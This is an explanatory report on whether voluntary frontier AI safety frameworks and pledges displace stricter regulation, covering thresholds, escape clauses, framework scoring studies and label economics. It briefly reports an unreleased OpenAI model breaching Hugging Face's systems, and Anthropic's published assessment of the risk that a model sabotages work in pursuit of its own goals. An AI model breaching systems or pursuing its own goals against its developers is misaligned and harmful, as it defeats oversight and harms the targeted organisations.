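# Whether weak voluntary AI safety commitments displace stricter standards and win acceptance

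## What AI developers have promised and what makes a threshold weak

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise about AI safety that no law requires a company to make or keep. Since 2023, most leading frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability) have made such promises, some jointly at the invitation of governments and some on their own. The usual result is a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and how it will respond to the results. The developer writes and interprets the framework and may revise it. Critics suspect that frameworks that demand little of developers prevent stricter rules, and that customers and officials treat these frameworks as proof of safety. Defenders see the frameworks as an early version of future law.

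METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. A threshold is the test result or level of risk at which the developer has to act.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, gave its general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

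In his worked example, the capability, which he calls a tripwire, is advising a malicious person through the production and release of a chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and the model would give them a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. Once a model can do that, the developer may release it only in ways that prevent a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also store the model weights (the numerical parameters needed to run the model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot manage this should not release the model or even keep it.

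Nobody can test for the tripwire directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices build real weapons. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions on chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to manage the real task. A good score is less conclusive, but a cautious developer acts on it anyway to leave a safety margin.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out tests, capability thresholds and the safeguards each threshold requires. The company runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and it sets in advance the scores that would suggest a dangerous capability. In biology, the threshold it calls High is the ability to give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. If a model crosses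 that threshold, OpenAI promises to put security controls and safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to the public. The more severe threshold, Critical, also imposes duties during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown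 flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

So crossing a threshold can come with substantial work, but it is harder to tell how much of that work the commitment caused. In July another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the company's stronger safeguards from that incident. A company with no framework might also have tightened its security after such a breach.

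### The White House and Seoul commitments

Governments collected two sets of joint promises. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced the first set, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated audio and images recognisable, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to study harms to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

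Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023. The text contained no threshold. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies had promised to red-team their models without explaining how the results would affect release decisions. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

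The second set of commitments, made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, introduced thresholds. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories: the seven from the White House list, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

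Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, lets each company choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. Some companies never chose any thresholds. The twelve frameworks METR listed in December 2025 all came from Seoul signatories, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had no framework from several signatories, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

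### Four ways for a threshold to be weak

Under a weak threshold, a company does roughly what it would have done anyway. A threshold can be weak in four ways, and a single framework may combine them.

A threshold may be set too high. Meta ties its thresholds to what a model would "uniquely enable", in the wording that METR quotes, so a model that made an attack easier but not newly possible could stay below the critical level, at which Meta promises to stop development. A high threshold does spare harmless models expensive precautions. OpenAI limits its framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because, it says, the worst risks should get attention in proportion. Outsiders also have trouble judging whether a threshold is too high, because capabilities improve. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the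 Critical level, but Astra reached that level in cybersecurity less than a year and a half later.

A threshold may be worded too vaguely for anyone to establish that a model has crossed it. Microsoft defines its High level for weapons as a "meaningful uplift" to a person of medium skill and gives no figure. It defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science of measurement is young, which is true, but a company that would rather not find its model over the threshold can use the same flexibility. Safeguards can be vague too. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment".

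A threshold can also be clear enough but trigger no firm duty. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined capability levels and a range of possible mitigations, but left the company to decide case by case which mitigations to apply at each level. Karnofsky notes this gap in his Carnegie Endowment paper, and adds that Google intended to close it in a later version. The opening of xAI's framework is looser still, describing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

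The last route is a waiver. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. Under its own conditions, it must confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Karnofsky defends "escape clauses" of this general type, arguing that a careful developer who stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The argument has force, but such a clause makes the promise least secure under heavy competition, when a company has most reason to break it.

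A company's right to rewrite its framework works as a broader waiver, though the company can use it to tighten its commitments as well as loosen them. Under OpenAI's table of duties for a Critical model, staff must halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI decides what ends the halt. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and it described the changes as a tightening.

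### Displacement and acceptance

Critics of weak commitments make two claims that need different evidence. The first, displacement, is that a stricter standard would have been adopted if the weaker voluntary one had not existed. The second is that weak commitments win acceptance, meaning that a buyer or regulator decides a label is enough and asks for no further evidence. A label is any public sign that a company meets a standard, such as a certificate, a signature on a pledge, or a published framework.

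Weak voluntary commitments can win acceptance without displacing stricter standards. For example, a hospital may buy an AI system because of the developer's framework while the local legislature passes a demanding law. Displacement can also occur without acceptance, as when a lenient scheme draws companies away from a strict one even though no buyer considers either.

Acceptance is easier to observe than displacement. A researcher can look at what a buyer asked for before it signed, though a buyer who asked for nothing may have been indifferent to safety rather than reassured by a label. Displacement means that a country's rules some years after its companies made a pledge are less strict than they would have been by the same date without the pledge. A researcher can look up the actual rules but cannot observe the rules the country would otherwise have had.

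This is why a weak pledge followed by no law is little evidence that the pledge prevented one. The White House commitments date from 2023, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI regulation. Congress might have passed nothing even without the commitments. The causation may even run the other way, since a government that cannot pass a bill has good reason to ask companies for promises instead. Better, though still inconclusive, evidence about R₀ would be a legislator who cites the pledge as a reason to vote no, a bill that shrinks to match the pledge after companies lobby for it, or a similar jurisdiction that had no pledge and went on to legislate.

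### Replacement, prototype or neither

The first hypothesis is that pledges replace rules, because they give politicians something to announce and let opponents of a bill argue that industry is already handling the problem. Ee and O'Brien left open in 2023 whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Sceptics often point to broken promises. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris summit of February 2025, recalls that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and had just dropped the promise. It adds that once one company cuts corners, competition presses the others to do the same. These are good reasons to think pledges are insufficient, but they do not show that pledges prevent laws, and a conspicuous breach could just as easily prompt one.

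Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper is the main statement of the second hypothesis, that pledges serve as prototypes for rules. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test a model for dangerous capabilities or how much protection was enough, and he thought voluntary trials might be the fastest way to learn. He sketched a timetable in which, over one or two years, more institutions would publish commitments and developers would find out which tests and safeguards were practical. Formal standards and outside audits would come next, then regulation built on whatever had worked. He did not think promises alone would be enough, and thought developers should eventually face stricter regulation than they would impose on themselves. Karnofsky helped design these commitments, so he is not neutral, but others made similar arguments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report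 on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government announcement and said they would obviously need regulation alongside them. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, because airlines' voluntary practices later formed the basis of federal rules. He adds that courts judging negligence look at what other companies in an industry usually do, so a common voluntary practice can acquire some legal weight before any legislature acts.

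There is already evidence for this view. Zhang and colleagues find the same structure in California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, in New York's RAISE Act of December 2025, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two state laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. That is close to Karnofsky's timetable, and it counts against the claim that pledges always prevent legislation.

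The third hypothesis is that pledges make little difference to either outcome. On this view, laws pass or fail because of elections, accidents and lobbying, and companies pledge to do what they were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI both had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the central promise required little new work from them. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the Paris deadline, which suggests that the pledge prompted at least some signatories to write one. This timing doesn't show whether the pledge influenced any legislature.

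More than one of these hypotheses may be right. Legislators in California could use a pledge as a model for a law, while those in Washington use it as an excuse not to regulate. Both effects could also shape a single law, if legislators copy the form of the frameworks and drop a stricter bill that would have set the thresholds itself. Senate Bill 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses but lets the developer define them.

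## How much the published safety frameworks require

Where a law lets each developer define its own thresholds, how much it requires depends largely on what the developer writes. The relevant measure is stringency, or how much a standard makes a company do that it would not have done anyway. Stringency is hard to observe because nobody knows how the company would have behaved without a framework, so researchers have measured related things instead. Some have scored how much the frameworks specify, others have examined who can override them, and one group has checked whether companies can show that they kept an earlier set of promises.

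### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. They worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if it never mentions the practice, 50 percent if it gives moderate detail with important gaps, and 100 percent if its commitment is exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored each part first, and two colleagues then checked all the scores for consistency.

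In the study's 2026 revision, Anthropic scores highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and Cohere scores lowest at 8 percent. The study divides risk management into four parts, and no company reaches 50 percent in any of them.

| Part of the framework | Highest score | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
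| Treating risks through security and safeguards | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows a hypothetical company to which Stelling and colleagues gave the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion. It scores 54 percent, three times the median, so a typical developer could triple its score by copying provisions that its competitors have already published. This is good evidence that most frameworks are less thorough than they need to be, but weaker evidence that the full combination is practical. Companies outside the five leading developers hold 16 of the 65 best scores, and a company with less capable models may find it easy to promise a lot.

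The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. It is narrowest in risk analysis, where even the best provisions add up to only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have neglected to adopt known governance practices, while the methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. If so, a low governance score reflects worse on a company than a low risk analysis score.

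The frameworks contain few numbers, and eight of the twelve companies score 10 percent or less for quantitative thresholds. OpenAI sets one of the few thresholds, for AI that improves AI. It is met when a generational advance, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. No company gives a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of evasion attempts that may succeed. No company says how probable a catastrophe would have to be before it refused to accept the risk. Most frameworks do better on procedure, and ten of the twelve score at least 50 percent for explaining how the company decides whether a model goes ahead. But executives usually have final authority, and no company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

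These scores are only a rough guide to stringency. Amazon scored highest on security, at 74 percent, because its framework spends nearly three pages describing its security, including the encryption standards and the Amazon service that manages the keys. Amazon would presumably encrypt its models without a safety framework, so a detailed passage can earn a high score while changing little about what the company does. The scale is also coarse. On commitments to stop when safeguards prove inadequate, xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" earned 50 percent, the same as OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level.

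The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in a young field. They score whether a commitment is present but cannot tell whether a threshold is set at a sensible level. They disclose one conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The comparison between companies therefore deserves less weight than the finding that the companies as a group leave so much unspecified.

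### Commitments that became looser

Two developers revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, so applying the same criteria to both versions could show the direction of change. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately. In the August version, xAI says that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it dropped both the commitment to outside testing of safeguards and the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

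Google DeepMind made more technical changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, both from 2025. Version 2.0 set a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no figure. The company also merged two cybersecurity thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one general definition. It had promised to update its safety arguments through red-teaming, but now says it may update them if it considers this necessary. It replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". But version 3.0 is the only one of the twelve frameworks to cover all four kinds of risk the study looked for: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research that runs out of control.

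Neither company gave clear reasons for these changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have learned that an old commitment was badly designed, or may have simplified a document without changing its practice. But if a doubling was the wrong figure, Google DeepMind could have said so and proposed another. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed a mistake or backed away from its commitment.

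Anthropic's own loosening is easier to follow because it keeps a public log of revisions. It reported there that a 2024 review found its latest evaluations had finished three days late on a three-month schedule. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, haste produced worse tests. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a foreign state. ASL-3 is the stricter of the two sets of safeguards that Anthropic had then defined in detail. Anthropic called this change a minor revision, but made it in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 for a model.

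### Measuring risk against a rival's model

Several frameworks make a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's waiver and Meta's "uniquely enable" test, both described earlier, are examples. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a deployment on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors already pose. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

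Such clauses could loosen safeguards across the industry without any developer breaking a promise. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers already have an alternative, so a second developer would add less risk and could relax its own safeguards. A third could then do the same by comparing itself with both. OpenAI's clause requires the company to stay more protective than its rival, but OpenAI would still be measuring itself against the least careful developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has replied that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a developer whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may need some way of coordinating.

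The choice of comparison can greatly change what a framework requires, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer asks 100 novices to plan the production of a known pathogen in a safe laboratory simulation. Ten succeed with only the tools of 2021, 30 with the developer's new model, and 28 with a similar model that a rival released two months earlier without special safeguards. Three invented frameworks treat this result as follows.

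- Framework A compares the model with the tools of 2021. The model adds 20 successes per hundred, which the company counts as meaningful help, so it must put safeguards in place before release.
- Framework B counts only what the new model makes possible beyond other available models. The model adds 2 successes per hundred, the company finds no threshold crossed, and it owes nothing further.
- Framework C uses the same comparison as A, so the model crosses the threshold. But the company may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without them, and here a rival has.

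Without the rival's model, all three companies would have to act, since B's comparison would also show 20 extra successes. The frameworks differ only when another developer has already been careless, and under B only the first developer to release has to act.

Framework B has some logic, because safeguards on a second model may stop few attacks if anyone can download the rival's. But the rival may later withdraw or repair its model, leaving the model released under Framework B as the unprotected one, even though the comparison that justified its release no longer holds. A rule of this type therefore needs to require the company to repeat the comparison after release. Most of the frameworks do not commit companies to regular evaluations. Seven of the twelve score 10 percent or less for saying how often the company will test.

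### Who can override OpenAI's framework

A scoring exercise gives a company credit for describing a safety committee, but Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) asked whether anyone has to follow the committee's advice. Their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analyses OpenAI's April 2025 framework using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users.

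The theory uses a few verbs to classify how an object affects what people do. An online form requests an answer if the box is optional and demands one if the form will not submit without it. A "staff only" sign discourages entry, and a locked door refuses it. An object can also encourage an action or merely allow it. Users can get around all of these except demands and refusals. The theory also takes into account whether the user knows about an option, is able to use it, and has the standing in the institution to do so.

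Coggins and colleagues first compared the risks that OpenAI chose to evaluate with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They then identified the framework's three decision-makers: the chief executive (or a designee), the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Finally, they assigned verbs to passages that give each party a role. For example, they coded the sentence that lets leadership "approve or reject" the group's recommendations as "allow" for rejecting safety advice and "request" for answering to the board.

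They report that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of a small minority of risks and requires evaluation of none. By their count, OpenAI gives low priority to 21 of the 24 risk categories. They also report that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if other developers have done so. The evidence is clearest for the last finding. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice, and can decide without it, because the text states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, but the board itself judges when that is necessary.

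The finding about Medium capability is weaker. OpenAI released o1 after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks, and later removed the levels "low" and "medium" from the framework because, it said, they had played no part in operations. Since the Medium label triggered no duty, removing it did not change how the framework treated such models. "Allows" would fit the evidence better than "encourages", and any framework with a threshold allows the release of models below it.

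The claim that OpenAI's framework requires nothing depends a good deal on the method used to assess it. Coggins and colleagues observe that the framework is materially "nothing more than a PDF file", but the same is true of a statute. Courts give statutes their force, and voluntary commitments by definition have no court to enforce them, so all of them will fail this test. The tables in the paper also omit the framework's strictest passage, which calls for a halt in development at the Critical level. The paper says that the chief executive co-led the board's safety committee, but its source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which does not establish who sat on it a year later.

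Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for its advisory group and 90 percent for board oversight, among the highest marks in their study. Coggins and colleagues read much the same passages and found that the chief executive can ignore the group's advice, which the scores don't reflect. Both readings are accurate, because OpenAI describes its procedure well but leaves the decision with the person who has the strongest commercial reason to release a model.

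### What Anthropic removed from its policy in 2026

Anthropic has since replaced the framework that scored highest in the study of twelve. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise in its general form.

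The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the old version presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments. It also says that Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

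Anthropic's recommendation for the industry and its plan for itself differ most clearly for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Its own plan is mostly a list of activities. It will complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its safeguards and publish what it finds. Anthropic could do all of this and still not achieve the outcome it recommends for the industry. It has also stopped listing required controls for future capability levels, because it came to consider such lists too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

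Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that its risks are contained, and Anthropic must then match them. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor. The old policy already let Anthropic go ahead if it found that a rival had done so without equivalent safeguards, so the commitment has weakened less than it first appears. But waiting used to be the default, and now Anthropic has to wait only if it finds that its rivals are far behind or suitably careful.

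Anthropic added several disclosure requirements in exchange. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the threats, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has withheld too much for a reader to judge the conclusion. Anthropic will also grade itself on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it, but it need not delay a model in the meantime.

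In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models arrived before the results. Second, government action had been slow and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels alone. The announcement cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

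These reasons do not all support the same change. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests, or to act before the results are certain, and Anthropic says it did apply safeguards as a precaution in the doubtful cases. Only the argument about competitors bears on the promise itself. It is close to Karnofsky's defence of escape clauses, but adds that a careful developer who stops alone also loses its ability to do safety research. That could well be true, but it is also a convenient conclusion for a company that wants to keep building, and by Anthropic's own account the situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic could instead have kept the old promise and defined the higher levels, which were still undefined, so that they were easy to meet. That option, which it rejected, would have been worse in one respect, since outsiders might have taken years to notice.

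The announcement also contains some of the better evidence that a framework can be stringent. Anthropic says it developed more accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with ASL-3. This is the company's own account, and a commercial developer might have built such filters anyway.

Anthropic has revised its policy four times since version 3.0. According to the log, version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified the threshold for AI research. Version 3.2, later that month, modestly tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. By August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its April 2025 framework. A buyer or official who relies on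 any of these documents therefore needs to know which version applied on the day a model was released.

### Whether companies kept their White House promises

The findings above are about what companies wrote. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of how companies acted. They studied the eight commitments that seven companies made in July 2023. Eight more companies signed on that September and Apple did in July 2024, for a total of sixteen.

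The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the original document. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. For each company, they gathered what it had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from unclear wording in the commitments, such as what counts as "advancing privacy".

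The sixteen companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where eleven companies received zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. The company scores it reports fit the lower figure.

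Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The companies had promised to publish some information, such as the limitations of their models, but not proof that they kept every commitment. They also have good reasons not to disclose how they protect model weights, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero on that commitment.

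The scores can also overstate what companies do. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, several of them because they made no audio or image models. Every company satisfied an indicator on information sharing by joining a government consortium. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

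The study also has no earlier measurement to compare with, which makes it harder to judge stringency. Companies that scored well may have changed their behaviour after July 2023, or they may have signed because they already behaved that way. All sixteen companies report what their models can do, and Wang and colleagues remark that the market clearly rewards this. They recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months saying what they did for each commitment, partly to show what they changed.

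### Practice that goes beyond the text

A defender of the frameworks can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that they matter little. Stelling and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a company may do more than it publicly promises. Company lawyers have good reason to prefer "may" to "will", particularly now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. On this view, a company can write a vague framework out of caution and still behave well.

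In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, which gives this some support. Its framework did not clearly require the pause. The framework requires a halt once a model reaches the Critical level, but in August OpenAI only suspected that Astra had reached it, and did not announce that it had until 1 September. The pause was also narrower than the halt in the framework, since work that met OpenAI's stricter security requirements could continue. The framework may still have mattered, because without a Critical level OpenAI would have had no particular reason to investigate whether Astra had reached it.

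That month, according to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI also paused frontier reinforcement-learning training, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The framework's duties to halt depend on a model's capability, not on incidents such as the July breach of Hugging Face. It would therefore have required this second pause only if the models in training had reached the Critical level.

Anthropic went beyond its written policy in a smaller way. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, so the policy did not require a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised to do so when it launched the previous model, because it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the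 threshold.

Companies can also do less than their frameworks require. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A buyer who reads only the frameworks would miss both xAI's failure and OpenAI's caution.

Anthropic says in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even where the policy does not require it. A pause that no framework requires protects people while it lasts, but the company can end it at any time without breaking a promise that customers or regulators could point to.

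## How a lenient label takes adopters from a strict one

A developer that makes a strict safety commitment takes on costs that a competitor with a weaker one avoids. Customers are less likely to reward the stricter developer if they can't tell the two commitments apart. Economists have studied this problem mainly with eco-labels, the marks on products such as timber, paper and fish that show the producer met an environmental standard. Hundreds exist, some strict and some lenient, and many producers can choose between several. Displacement starts when a company that would have adopted a strict label takes a lenient one because it is available. If enough companies do the same, the strict label may weaken or disappear.

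### When buyers cannot tell the labels apart

Suppose buyers value a strict label at 10 and a lenient one at 2. Meeting the strict standard costs a seller 6, and meeting the lenient one costs 1. All sellers face the same costs, and buyers pay whatever they believe a label is worth.

If buyers can tell the labels apart, sellers choose the strict one, which gains them 4 rather than the 1 they would gain from the lenient one. If buyers can't tell them apart and expect an even mix, they pay 6 for either. A strict seller then gains nothing and a lenient seller gains 5, so sellers move to the lenient label. Buyers gradually notice that labelled products are worse than they expected, and the price falls, reaching 2 once every seller has moved. At that price a seller still gains 1 from the lenient label but would lose 4 by returning to the strict one.

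| Situation | Price, strict | Gain, strict | Price, lenient | Gain, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can tell the labels apart | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Buyers cannot, and expect half of each | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Buyers cannot, and all sellers have moved | 2 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

By the end, buyers pay 2 for something worth 2, so nobody is deceiving anyone. But a product that creates 1 in value has replaced one that created 4, and no seller can reverse this alone.

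A strict label can be more profitable than a lenient one even if some buyers are uninformed. Suppose informed buyers read the standards and pay 10 for the strict label and 2 for the lenient one, while the rest pay the same price for both. The strict label then earns 8 more from each informed buyer and nothing extra from the others, but its standard costs 5 more per sale to meet. It is more profitable if more than five buyers in eight are informed. If the strict standard cost only 1 more to meet, the two labels would be equally profitable with one informed buyer in eight.

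*Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) models what buyers infer from a label when they do not know how strict its standard is. The product's quality and the label's standard are both fixed, and only the seller knows them. If both are measured from 0 to 100 and every value is equally likely, buyers expect a quality of 50 before they see a label. A label would raise that estimate to 75 on average if they knew the standard, but raises it only to 67 if they do not. This is because seeing the label also leads them to think the standard is probably easy, which lowers their estimate of it from 50 to 33.

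Buyers who see a label on a product they distrust conclude that the label must be easy to get. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member. The effect is strongest for sellers with bad reputations, who gain little from a label even if they have really improved.

Adding labels makes the problem worse. A buyer who cannot rank the labels learns only that the seller met the easiest of them. On the same assumptions, four labels of unknown difficulty raise the estimate to just 58, and a very large number of labels leaves it close to 50. Even then, reputable sellers may keep paying for labels because buyers would be suspicious of a seller without one. Sellers that share a label also affect each other's reputations. A respected company makes the label more believable, which attracts disreputable companies,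 and their arrival gives the respected company a reason to leave.

This model holds quality fixed, so unlike the numerical example, it does not show sellers cutting their effort. Harbaugh and colleagues also think it suits consumer markets better than markets for raw materials, where professional buyers have good reason to find out what a standard means. Trying to solve the problem by making labels easier to understand can backfire. Kennedy, Martin, Maxwell and their co-authors (2018) modelled buyers who can spend effort on learning what labels mean, and found plausible cases in which reducing the effort required left the environment worse off.

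### Choosing a friendly certifier

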